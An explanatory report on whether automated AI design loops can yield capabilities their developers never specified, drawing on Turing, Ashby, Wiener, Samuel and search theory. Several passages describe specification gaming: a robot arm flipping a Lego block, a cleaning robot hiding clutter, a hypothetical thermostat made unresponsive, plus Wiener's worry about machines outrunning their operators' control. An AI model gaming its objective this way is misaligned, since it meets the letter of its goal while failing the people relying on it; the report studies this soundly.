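# Can automated AI design produce capabilities that its developers did not intend?

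## What is an unintended capability, and what is a design cycle?

A capability is anything an AI system can do under some conditions, whether or not it tends to do it. It is unintended if the system's developers did not ask for it. Developers build most modern AI systems by setting up an automatic procedure that proposes a design, tests it and keeps it if it scores well, rather than by writing the system line by line. AI now does much of the proposing and testing. Such a procedure can produce capabilities that nobody specified in advance.

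A design cycle is one round of proposing a design, testing it, and keeping or discarding it. A design loop repeats this cycle many times. The specification is the goal the developers set for the loop, as written into its tests, scores and constraints. The evaluator is the test, simulator, score or judge that determines which designs are kept.

### How a design cycle works

Suppose a company wants software to control the heating in ordinary houses. Its engineers specify that the occupants should be comfortable and the system should use little energy. They measure discomfort by how often people adjust the thermostat by hand, and they build a simulator from a year of readings in real homes. The controller receives the indoor temperature and humidity, the weather outside and the thermostat setting. For each simulated day, the evaluator computes a score by adding the number of kilowatt-hours used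 to five points for every manual adjustment, and lower scores are better. A design that uses 30 kilowatt-hours and leads to one adjustment scores 35. A design that uses 24 and leads to one adjustment scores 29, so the loop keeps the second design, makes altered copies of it, runs them through the same simulator, and repeats.

After thousands of rounds, the engineers examine the winning design and find that it can detect whether anyone is home. People give off heat and moisture, and they open doors. The controller detects these signs in its readings and lets the house cool when they are absent. Nobody adjusts a thermostat in an empty house, so this saves energy without reducing comfort.

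Researchers judge real systems of this kind on the same two measures. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review covering heating, ventilation and air conditioning, lists a trial of about seven and a half weeks in an office with 30 workers. The trial recorded energy savings of 47.9% and a 26.4% gain in comfort.

Design loops also work on mathematics. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs, to 67 problems. A run begins with a few simple programs. In each generation, the system selects some of the higher-scoring programs, and its generator, a large language model (an AI model trained on vast amounts of text, including code), writes changed versions of them. An evaluator, usually code supplied by the user, runs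 each new program and gives it a numerical score. The higher-scoring programs form the pool for the next generation.

The user specifies what counts as success, but few people can do so completely at the start. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, compares this to ordinary science, where many details of an experiment emerge only once the work is under way. Users therefore often revise their specification after seeing what the loop produces.

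### What does the proposing

The simplest way to propose a design is to change an existing one at random. Georgiev and colleagues explain the method with a puzzle about networks: draw as many lines as possible between 50 points without creating a triangle or a closed circuit of four lines. A program starts from a random network and adds or removes a few lines at a time. The score is the number of lines, less a penalty for any forbidden shapes. The program keeps changes that raise the score and continues until no small change helps. Programmers call this hill-climbing. Its well-known weakness is that the program may stop there even when a very different network would score much higher. Evolutionary algorithms reduce this problem by keeping a population of designs and mutating many of them at once. In both methods the changes are random, and only the evaluator's scores guide the search.

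Gradient training replaces the blind change with a calculated one. A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn inputs into outputs. The training program measures the network's error with a cost function C. It then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the cost. That list of slopes is the gradient, and the program moves every weight a little way downhill at once:

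w_new = w_old − η∇C(w_old)

Here w stands for the weights, ∇C for the gradient and η for the step size. Proposing and testing are hardly separate in this method. The latest measurement of error determines the next change, and the program usually keeps that change without checking it further. Chance still affects the result through the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

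In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, chance also affects which actions the system tries. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for moving a mug closer to the sink and penalised for breaking it. The developers write the reward, and the robot finds a way to get the mug to the sink through its own trials.

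The newest kind of proposer is an AI model that writes designs. In AlphaEvolve, as Georgiev and colleagues describe it, a language model makes changes that respect the grammar of the code and draw on the logic of the parent programs and the user's advice, rather than "random character flips". A single proposal can therefore replace a whole method. For most of the 67 problems, the evolving programs searched for the mathematical object instead of constructing it directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it could, and a single proposal from the language model could start a search through millions of candidates that used little computation.

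Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, described a smaller loop in March 2026. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an AI coding agent spent two days looking for ways to speed up the training of a small language model. It had one file to edit, one number to improve and a time limit for each experiment. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. With the same 20 changes, a somewhat larger model trained 11% faster. Critics replied that AI laboratories had used automated tuning, known as AutoML, for years. But those older tools tend to choose their changes by random variation or evolutionary algorithms, while Karpathy's agent could read research papers and form a hypothesis about what to try.

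One loop can contain another. In Karpathy's 700 experiments, an AI model proposed changes to the code, and each experiment was itself a training run that used gradients to update the weights.

### Unrequested, unforeseen and unwanted

In this report, an "unintended capability" is an ability that the system's specification does not call for. "Unintended" can also mean unforeseen (the developers did not expect the ability) or unwanted (they would rather the system lacked it), but the term as used here implies neither of these, nor that the ability did any harm.

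The heating controller's ability to detect people is unrequested because the specification covers only comfort and energy. The engineers' score rewarded any controller that saved energy in empty houses, but they left open how it would do so. If every means of raising a score counted as requested, no successful design loop could produce an unrequested ability, and the word would be useless.

Whether the ability was unforeseen depends on the engineers' experience, since a team that had worked on thermostats before might well have predicted it. Its consequences determine whether it is unwanted. The engineers may be pleased with the lower bills, but less pleased with the same design when they realise that the controller's logs record when each house is empty, which could help a burglar.

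Developers can expect an ability without wanting it. For example, developers who train a model to find security holes so that owners can repair them may fully expect that the model could also help an attacker, even though they did not request that use and do not want it.

A surprising ability can still be welcome. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game broke a convention that players learn when young. David Silver, who led the work, recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, which was what its developers had asked for.

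In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) contrast Move 37 with a case from robotics. Researchers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down. Nobody had foreseen either solution, but only the specification for Go matched what the developers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place such cases on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. That seems right, since whether a solution is unwanted depends on somebody's wishes, which nobody could determine by inspecting the design alone.

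### Capability, tendency and specification gaming

A system may be able to do something but hardly ever do it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive assignment but still produce poor or unfair ones because of an age or gender bias, which more capability would not fix.

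The two also behave differently under measurement. A standard model in testing treats capability as a number θ and the difficulty of a task as a number b on the same scale. The probability of success is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and a sets how sharply success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half, and extra ability never lowers it. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a curve that rises at a lower limit b_l by one that falls at an upper limit b_u:

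P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity and A is a scaling factor. The resulting curve is hill-shaped, with success likely only in a band in the middle. One test question offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very reckless system and a timid one will both choose badly, even if both can do the arithmetic.

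Tests measure behaviour, which is an imperfect guide to capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it successfully. If the engineers tested their heating controller only in houses that were never empty, they would see no sign that it can detect absence, even though it can. A test that finds no sign of an ability is weak evidence that the ability is missing, unless the test created the conditions in which the ability would show.

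Specification gaming, a separate concept, means meeting the letter of the specification while missing its purpose. Dharna and colleagues write that machine learning methods often "give you what you asked for but not what you wanted". The upturned Lego block is a clear example. Krakovna and colleagues say that to rule it out, the researchers would also have had to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the block line up with the blue one. They add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so exact specification matters more as algorithms improve.

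The heating controller does not game its specification by detecting people, because it really does keep the occupants comfortable and save energy. If it also ran the thermostat's buttons, a design could game the specification by making them respond so slowly that people gave up using them. This would cut the number of adjustments but leave the house cold, and it would take no remarkable ability.

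### Chance, novelty and self-improvement

The phrase "algorithmic chance" has no settled technical meaning. Two similar phrases do, but neither describes what happens inside a design loop. An algorithmically random sequence is, roughly, a string of digits in which no computer program can find a pattern. Algorithmic probability assigns higher likelihoods to data that short programs can produce. Even "chance" is an ordinary concept rather than a technical term, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*, and philosophers have not agreed on an account of it.

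Here, algorithmic chance means random variation inside a search procedure, with an evaluator that keeps the variants that score well. The search needs both, because random changes alone would mostly produce broken heating controllers, and without variation the evaluator could only return the original design.

Some randomness seems to help even when the proposer is an AI model. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only their most capable language models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones. One explanation they offer is that the weaker models add variety, though their ideas are generally poorer. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes loops whose scores rise slightly through luck, without real progress, so a design that survives is not always better.

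A new function is accidental novelty if no person or system was aiming for it when it arose, and deliberate novelty if a person or system produced it on purpose.

Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build even better AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) includes both AI that automates research and AI that prepares training data for later models. Kahn notes that Karpathy's loop does not quite qualify, because his agent tuned a different and much smaller model.

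In bootstrapping, a system uses its existing ability to make itself more capable. Researchers disagree about how far this can go. J. Storrs Hall pointed out in 2007 that a system able to build its equal is not necessarily able to improve without limit.

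## Can a machine produce anything its designer did not put in?

The engineers in the heating example wrote the score, built the simulator and started the loop. One could object that they put the ability to detect empty houses into the controller themselves, without noticing. People were making objections of this kind before anyone had built a computer, and the argument tends to run together three separate claims:

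- Determination: the program, together with whatever the machine receives while it runs, fixes the output.
- Foresight: the designer knew what the output would be.
- Specification: the designer asked for that output.

If the engineers ran their loop twice with the same simulator and the same sequence of random changes, they would get the same controller both times. The program therefore determined the controller's ability to detect people, even though the engineers neither foresaw it nor asked for it.

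### Lovelace and Turing on originality

In the early 1840s Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She warned against exaggerating its powers, writing that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what "we know how to order it to perform".

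Lovelace thought a person had to know the steps the engine would follow, but not foresee the results. She wrote in her notes that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided somebody knew the series of operations. She even imagined people making up mathematical laws and using the engine to get results they would not otherwise have thought of, though she expected little from this beyond amusement. Her account is a reasonable description of a machine whose every step somebody has written out by hand.

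The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in an article on whether machines can think. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described the machines she knew but had not ruled out machines that could learn. He added that the Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any other digital computer. If even one digital computer can originate something, then the Analytical Engine could too, in principle.

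Turing then took up two variants of the objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be sure their own original work did not simply grow from what a teacher had planted. The second was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had calculated carelessly what they would do. This shows that people do not always foresee what a machine will do, but it is a weak argument because the surprise can come from a person's own mistakes, even with a machine as simple as a pocket calculator.

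Turing's diagnosis of the mistake is more useful. He wrote that people assume a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. An engineer can know every line of a program and still have to run it to find out what follows from them. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. The program fixed every reply, and Turing, who had the code, could presumably have worked one out by hand, so the example mainly shows how little an outsider can infer from behaviour.

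Turing's proposal for learning machines comes closer to a modern design loop. He suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then teaching it. The experimenter would try one child program, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared the changes between programs to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who traced the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it.

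Turing expected the teacher of a taught machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. This answers Lovelace better than his argument that machines often surprise him, because her objection assumes that somebody knows the steps the machine follows, and nobody knows them when the machine has been taught.

Turing thought that a machine whose rules change as it learns is still following its program, because the rules that govern learning stay the same and change only other, temporary rules. He suggested a parallel with the United States Constitution, presumably because it stays in force while the laws made under it come and go. A learning machine's behavior is therefore still determined, but its designer can foresee and specify less of it.

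Turing compared an idea put into a machine to a neutron entering an atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor). The disturbance dies away in a small pile but keeps growing in a large enough one. He asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical" in this sense, so that one idea led to a whole theory. He did not claim to have proved that machines could be original, and he described such passages as "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments.

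### Ashby's chess player

In 1952, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who built and studied self-regulating machines, asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected articles, connects this question with the Argument from Design. That argument infers the existence of God from the supposedly self-evident truth that a machine cannot show more design than its designer gave it.

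Suppose a mediocre player builds a chess machine and gives it rules for telling good moves from bad ones. Because the rules reflect his own understanding of the game, the machine will reject some of the best moves as blunders, much as a machine following Go players' conventions would have rejected AlphaGo's 37th move. Ashby concluded that the better moves must come from a source independent of the designer's opinions, and he proposed a random one. Since most random moves are bad, the machine also needs feedback. It plays many games, keeps the ways of playing that led to wins and drops those that led to losses. The designer has to supply only the rules of chess, including what counts as a win, and after enough games the machine may play better than he does.

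Ashby presented the argument at a conference on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). Two engineers there, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that randomness adds no information and that a machine could do just as well by going through the possibilities in order.

They were right that a random source contains no information about which moves are good. Ashby himself later illustrated this in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 characters, 73 binary digits are enough to write it down. Ashby imagined reading the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as binary digits, and calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. They produce false equations just as often. On this view,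 a child who doodles equations at random becomes a mathematician by learning to leave out the wrong ones.

The chess machine learns which moves are good from the results of its games. Each win or loss provides at most one bit of information, but over thousands of games these bits add up to knowledge the designer never had. The editor's introduction to Ashby's articles therefore says that the true designer of such a machine is the explicit designer together with the environment that sends it information. A machine that plays only against itself is a harder case, because its results follow from the rules of chess, which the designer did put in. Even then, the designer does not know the results until the games are played.

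Ashby's conclusion does not depend on his claim that the better moves must come from a random source, in which Wiesner and Bigelow had found a fault. A machine that tries every legal move in order will also try the ones its designer would have rejected, and if it keeps the moves that win, it can still outplay him. A program may not even need new rules for judging positions. It can sometimes beat its author with his own crude rules by looking further ahead than he can.

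Whether random or systematic search is faster depends on where the solutions lie. In 1950 Turing considered the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only answer is 81. Systematic search is faster here, because counting up from 51 reaches 81 on the 31st try, while picking numbers at random, with repeats allowed, takes about 149 tries on average. But Turing thought that a learning machine would usually have a great many satisfactory solutions to find, and that a systematic search might have to cross an enormous block with none in it before reaching them. If the solutions were instead the top 30 numbers in the range, counting up would take 120 tries to find one, and random picking would take about five on average.

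By 1956 Ashby had a general reply to critics who say that a device can select only what its designer made it select. Medieval engineers, he wrote, must often have said that no machine could put out more work than a man put in. Yet a stoker can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal. Energy is conserved throughout, but the coal releases far more when it burns than the stoker spends moving it.

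Ashby argued that selection can work in the same way. Suppose a man is deciding between two plumbers, Brown and Green, and chooses to telephone Green. His choice is one bit of selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, which takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The man specified the plumber without knowing the number. The method is limited, because the secretary can do this only if somebody has compiled a directory. A machine that selects better than its designer needs information from somewhere else, just as the stoker needs coal.

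Ashby had already built a device, the homeostat, that worked on this principle. It consisted of four boxes of components that acted on one another, and it was designed to keep four needles steady at their central positions. If the needles did not settle, the machine kept changing the settings in the boxes until they did. It drew the settings from about 300,000 combinations, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. He specified where the needles should rest, but did not foresee in detail which combinations would bring them there.

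Determination holds for the homeostat because everything it could try was already in the printed table before anyone switched it on. Ashby noted that a designer could connect a noisy vacuum tube instead of using the table. Even someone who knew the whole program could not then predict what the machine would try next. Physical noise therefore breaks determination, but it makes little practical difference to the other two claims, since Ashby could not foresee the successful settings in either case.

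### Wiener against Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the MIT mathematician who named cybernetics, rejected "in its entirety" the popular belief that a machine can produce only what has been put into it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous.

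His main evidence was a program developed at IBM that learned to play checkers (draughts). Wiener describes the general method. The designer lists some factors that can be measured on the board, such as the value of the pieces and their mobility, and gives each a weight. In the simplest version, the program scores a possible play as

V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f is the measurement of one factor and each w is its weight. It then makes the play with the highest score. If the weights never change, opponents find the program rigid and can beat it repeatedly with the same tricks. A learning program stops between games, goes back over the record, and works out which weights correspond best to the games it won.

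Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs were markedly better at checkers than the people who had programmed them. They were still clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy throughout the game. But people who had played against them found both their tactics and their weighting of the factors original.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", in answer to an article that had retold the genie story from the *Arabian Nights*. Except when it malfunctions, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by following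 the programmer's rules.

Samuel is right that what was put into the machine determines its weights, as long as "put in" covers the record of past games as well as the program. Opponents supplied half the moves in that record.

Samuel's argument is weaker if "put in" means that the programmer had the result in mind. His word "derived" covers all the machine's work. To derive the final weights himself, Samuel would have had to do the same calculations as the program, over the same games. A programmer who could foresee his program's moves would also be unlikely to keep losing to it. Wiener therefore has the stronger argument on foresight. Samuel's own remark about subsidiary intentions explains how this happens, since a programmer can write down a goal and a rule without knowing what the rule will derive from the goal.

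Whether the designer specified a capability is less straightforward, because a designer can specify a goal without specifying the means. Samuel wanted a program that won at checkers, so he had asked for the ability to beat its programmer. He had not asked for any particular weights or the tactics that came from them, so Wiener is right that the machine produced methods nobody had specified. But those methods were useful only for winning at checkers, and the program could build them only from the factors it had been given. The heating controller is a stronger case, because its ability to detect people has uses outside heating.

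Samuel's exception for malfunctions also omits what Turing had called errors of conclusion, which a machine in perfect working order can make. Turing distinguished these from errors of functioning, which come from mechanical or electrical faults. A program that generalises from examples will sometimes reach a false conclusion by following its rules exactly. Similarly, a design loop can produce something its developers do not want without any part malfunctioning.

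Samuel wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. The second option would probably not have troubled Turing, who thought the whole mind might be mechanical. Nobody needs to settle this to decide whether designers can be wrong about what they have built, because even a machine with no will of its own can do something its designer neither foresaw nor specified.

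Wiener also overreached when he said that the checkers programs "most definitely escape" from the completely effective control of the people who made them, since someone who loses to a program can still switch it off. His better argument was that although people may be able to understand any machine they build sooner or later, a fast machine may finish its task long before they do. To stop it in time, they must know that something is going wrong. He compared an operator without this knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he does not feel where his limbs are.

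One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory with a program that maximises production. The owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He specified the program that determines the output, and failed only to foresee what it would lead to. Wiener also gave a graver example, a machine that learns military strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match what a country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices national survival.

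Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He wrote that people who saw automation as dangerous in this way were blaming the computer for human failings.

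Samuel preferred the earlier paper, in which Wiener had written that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will, but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel judged that conclusion "still valid". It fits the bottle factory exactly, but the owner still goes bankrupt even though the machine has no will of its own.

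## How does a search find a function that nobody specified?

The score in the heating example counts only kilowatt-hours and thermostat adjustments, so nothing in the loop specifies a controller that can detect people. Such a controller can arise by chance or through a series of small improvements. Once it exists, it can score better because it saves energy.

### Rare finds

Suppose that a random design has a small chance p of possessing some ability, and that the loop tests n designs independently. The chance that at least one of them has the ability is

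P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n lack it. If p is one in a million, a million trials succeed at least once with a probability of about 63%. A hundred thousand trials give about 10%, and three million give about 95%. An engineer would never expect to see such a design in a single test, but should expect one in a long run.

Many trials help only if the ability is not too rare. *Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009) discusses the phrase "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", which has 28 characters. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^28 strings of that length, or about 10^40. A computer that typed a billion random strings a second for the age of the universe would have less than one chance in ten trillion of producing the phrase.

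### Small improvements

A search can find much rarer designs if it can build on partial success. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible strings of 20 binary digits, so someone who guesses whole strings at random needs about a million tries on average to find a particular one.

Now let the score be the number of correct digits. A program starts with ten digits wrong, flips one digit at random, and keeps the change if the score rises. When k digits are wrong, a flip has a k/20 chance of correcting one of them, so the next improvement takes 20/k tries on average. The whole search takes

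20/10 + 20/9 + … + 20/1 ≈ 58.6 tries

or about 60 instead of a million. Doerr and Doerr (2013), in *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake*, analyse this method for strings of any length. By their formula, the program would need about 72 tries if it started with all 20 digits wrong. The last digit alone takes 20 tries on average, since only one flip in 20 corrects it.

This works because the score rises with every correct digit. If the complete string scored 1 and every other string scored 0, a flip would almost never change the score. *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (2024) covers this case for a program that also keeps changes that don't affect the score. The program accepts every change until it finds the answer, so its search is random and does no better than guessing.

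A loop can therefore build a complicated ability in steps if the partial versions are useful. An early heating controller might turn the heat down slightly whenever the humidity falls, which saves a little energy because the air is often drier when people are out. A later version might also respond to the sudden drop in temperature when somebody opens the front door. The loop keeps each change because it lowers the energy bill, and after enough changes the controller can detect when the house is empty.

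David Silver describes a similar process in AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, he says it stacked up "micro discoveries" millions of times over. During 40 days of training it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that Go players had refined over thousands of years. It then replaced some of them with its own, which top players now study.

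Gradient training also needs a score that changes gradually. In the commentary *AI is found, not designed*, Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, describes training as a search through the possible settings of trillions of parameters. Engineers choose the data, the network and the measure of error, but not the individual settings, so her claim that nobody programs these systems at all is too strong.

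### Selection for something the test does not measure

Suppose the loop has produced a million heating controllers, and 100 of them can detect whether anyone is home. Half of these detectors pass the test, because they save so much energy in empty houses. Only one in 1,000 of the other controllers passes.

| | Candidates | Share that passes | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can detect people | 100 | 1 in 2 | 50 |
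| Cannot detect people | 999,900 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 |

Detectors have gone from 0.01% of the candidates to about 5% of the survivors, although the test never measured detection. In general, if a fraction f of the candidates have an ability, and candidates with and without it pass at rates s and r, the share among the survivors is

f·s / (f·s + (1 − f)·r)

Detectors become more common among the survivors mainly because the ratio s/r is large, here 500. If detection made no difference to the score, both groups would pass at the same rate and detectors would remain at 0.01%, so the thousand or so survivors would probably include none. An ability that does not affect the score can still survive by luck if it belongs to a design that does well for other reasons.

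The engineers' chance of ending up with a detector may be higher than the 5% share suggests, because they will install the controller with the best score. If the detectors save the most energy, that controller will probably be one of them.

### Why a specification leaves so much open

Different designs can get the same score. One controller might save energy by detecting that a house is empty. Another might learn that the household is usually out on weekday mornings, and turn the heat down at nine o'clock without detecting whether anyone is home. If both use the same amount of energy and lead to the same number of manual adjustments, the specification does not distinguish between them, although they would behave differently on a public holiday.

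The test also leaves open what a design does in situations that the test never reaches. Suppose a controller receives 20 yes-or-no facts about the house each hour, such as whether the humidity has fallen, and either turns the heating on or leaves it off. It needs a response to each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of facts. A year of hourly readings from one house covers at most 8,760 combinations, one for each hour, so at least 1,039,816 responses have no effect on the score. Each controller that passes the test is therefore one of at least 2^1,039,816 controllers that behave identically throughout it.

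Real design methods are more likely to produce some of these controllers than others. They may favour short formulas, for instance, or rules that treat similar readings alike. These biases come from the search procedure, so engineers who look only at their specification will miss them. Hardware also has physical properties that a specification may not mention, and evolved electronic circuits have used some of them.

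Adding requirements narrows the choice, but each requirement excludes only what it covers. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that its developers reward for reducing visible clutter. It could earn the reward by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cupboards, because nobody required it to put them where they belong. The heating engineers could forbid their controllers to detect people only if they first thought of that possibility. They could then test for it by comparing each controller's behaviour in simulated houses with and without occupants.

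### The no-free-lunch theorems

The 20-digit example makes hill-climbing look like a generally good way to search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no method is better than another when averaged over every possible problem. Let f be a way of assigning scores to designs, m the number of different designs tested, and d the list of scores that the search sees. For any two search algorithms a₁ and a₂,

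Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over all possible f. A case with three designs shows why. If each design scores either 0 or 1, there are eight ways to assign the scores. Whatever order a program tests them in, it finds its first 1 on the first try in four of the eight cases, on the second try in two and on the third in one. In the remaining case there is no 1 to find. Seeing one score does not help the program choose what to test next, because among the cases that fit what it has seen, each untested design scores 1 exactly half the time.

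The one-digit-at-a-time program must therefore do worse on some other problems. Suppose a score rises with every wrong digit, except that the fully correct string scores highest. The program will then usually move away from the answer and get stuck at the string with every digit wrong.

The No Free Lunch theorems establish that a search does well to the extent that it fits the problems it is applied to. They do not imply that all methods perform equally well on the problems people actually have. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) writes that the theorems are in no sense an argument for treating all problems as equally likely. He adds that the uneven distribution of real problems is not enough to justify a given algorithm, since the unevenness might not suit it.

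Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe the exact condition under which all search methods perform equally well on average. Every problem in the set must be equally likely, and shuffling the scores among the designs must always produce another problem in the set. They report that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition. Heating problems don't satisfy it, because shuffling the scores could give a controller that heats to 20.1 degrees a completely different energy bill from one that heats to 20.0, which doesn't happen in real houses.

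*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) gives a stricter result. If blind tries succeed with probability p, a given algorithm can reach a success rate of q per try on at most a fraction p/q of the possible problems. For a one-in-a-million target and a success rate of one half, that is at most two problems in a million. This limit on the number of problems holds whatever distribution the real problems follow. Montañez writes that finding a good match between algorithm and problem requires insight or outside information, such as knowledge that the scores vary smoothly.

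In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready also show an exception that matters for programs like AlphaGo Zero. When a program trains a champion through self-play and the champion is judged by its worst result against an opponent, some algorithms do better than others even on average over all problems. For example, suppose one move is known to guarantee at least a draw. If the program finds a reply that defeats another move, it can skip the remaining replies to that move.

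None of these theorems rules out unintended capabilities, because they concern how quickly a search reaches high scores, not what else the high-scoring designs can do. They help explain why a loop fails to beat random search. When a loop does beat it, its method evidently fits the problem, and the specification still leaves most of the design undetermined.

### Who supplies the information?

Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, and Marks, an electrical engineer, use results of this kind to argue that search algorithms create no new information. They measure the help that a search receives as

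active information = log₂(q/p)

where p is the chance that a blind try succeeds and q is the chance with help. A lock with five wheels of ten digits has 100,000 combinations. Anyone who knows that all five digits are even has only 3,125 to try, a reduction by a factor of 32, so the clue is worth five bits. Dembski and Marks attribute such information to the programmer, who builds knowledge of the problem into the search. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, Dembski presents a later version of the claim, that searches only redistribute information that already exists.

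The measure is useful, and in some demonstrations the answer does come from the program's author. For example, a program that scores strings by how many letters match "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL" must contain that phrase. If it keeps each correct letter and redraws the others, it has about an even chance of finding the phrase within 100 rounds, because its author has already written the answer into the evaluator.

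The heating engineers did not give their search an answer. Their year of readings contained traces of people coming and going that nobody had examined. As Ashby argued about his chess player, the environment can supply what the designer does not know. Even if the loop merely transferred this information from the readings to the controller, the engineers neither asked for the resulting ability nor foresaw it. Limiting where information can come from does not ensure that the designers understand it.

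In *Fitness surfaces and searches*, Felsenstein and English (2015) reply to a related paper by Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert, in which any process that yields a result counts as a search, even one that ignores the score. Felsenstein and English consider a search through DNA sequences 1,000 bases long. At each step, it checks all 3,000 sequences that differ from the current one by one base and moves to the best. When English simulated this search with completely random scores, it typically stopped at a sequence that scored higher than 99.98% of all sequences.

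That result is less impressive than it sounds. The climber tests thousands of sequences, and the best of several thousand random picks would score about as well, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem. Felsenstein and English make a better argument from physics. When scores are random, changing one base is as disruptive as changing all 1,000. Under ordinary physical laws, most parts of an organism interact only weakly, so a small change usually has a small effect and climbing works. This information comes from physics, so no programmer has to supply it for each search.

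### Can a program produce endless novelty?

In Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020), Eric Holloway says he and Marks proved it "impossible to generate endless novelty through algorithmic techniques". Their theorem shows only that no algorithm can recognise unlimited novelty, which is a much weaker claim.

The theorem relies on a result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin about the complexity of a string, defined as the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose a program 1,000 digits long could search for a string of complexity greater than a million, prove that it had found one, and print it. The string's complexity could then be no more than about 1,000, because a program of that length printed it. This contradiction means that any fixed program can certify complexity only up to some limit.

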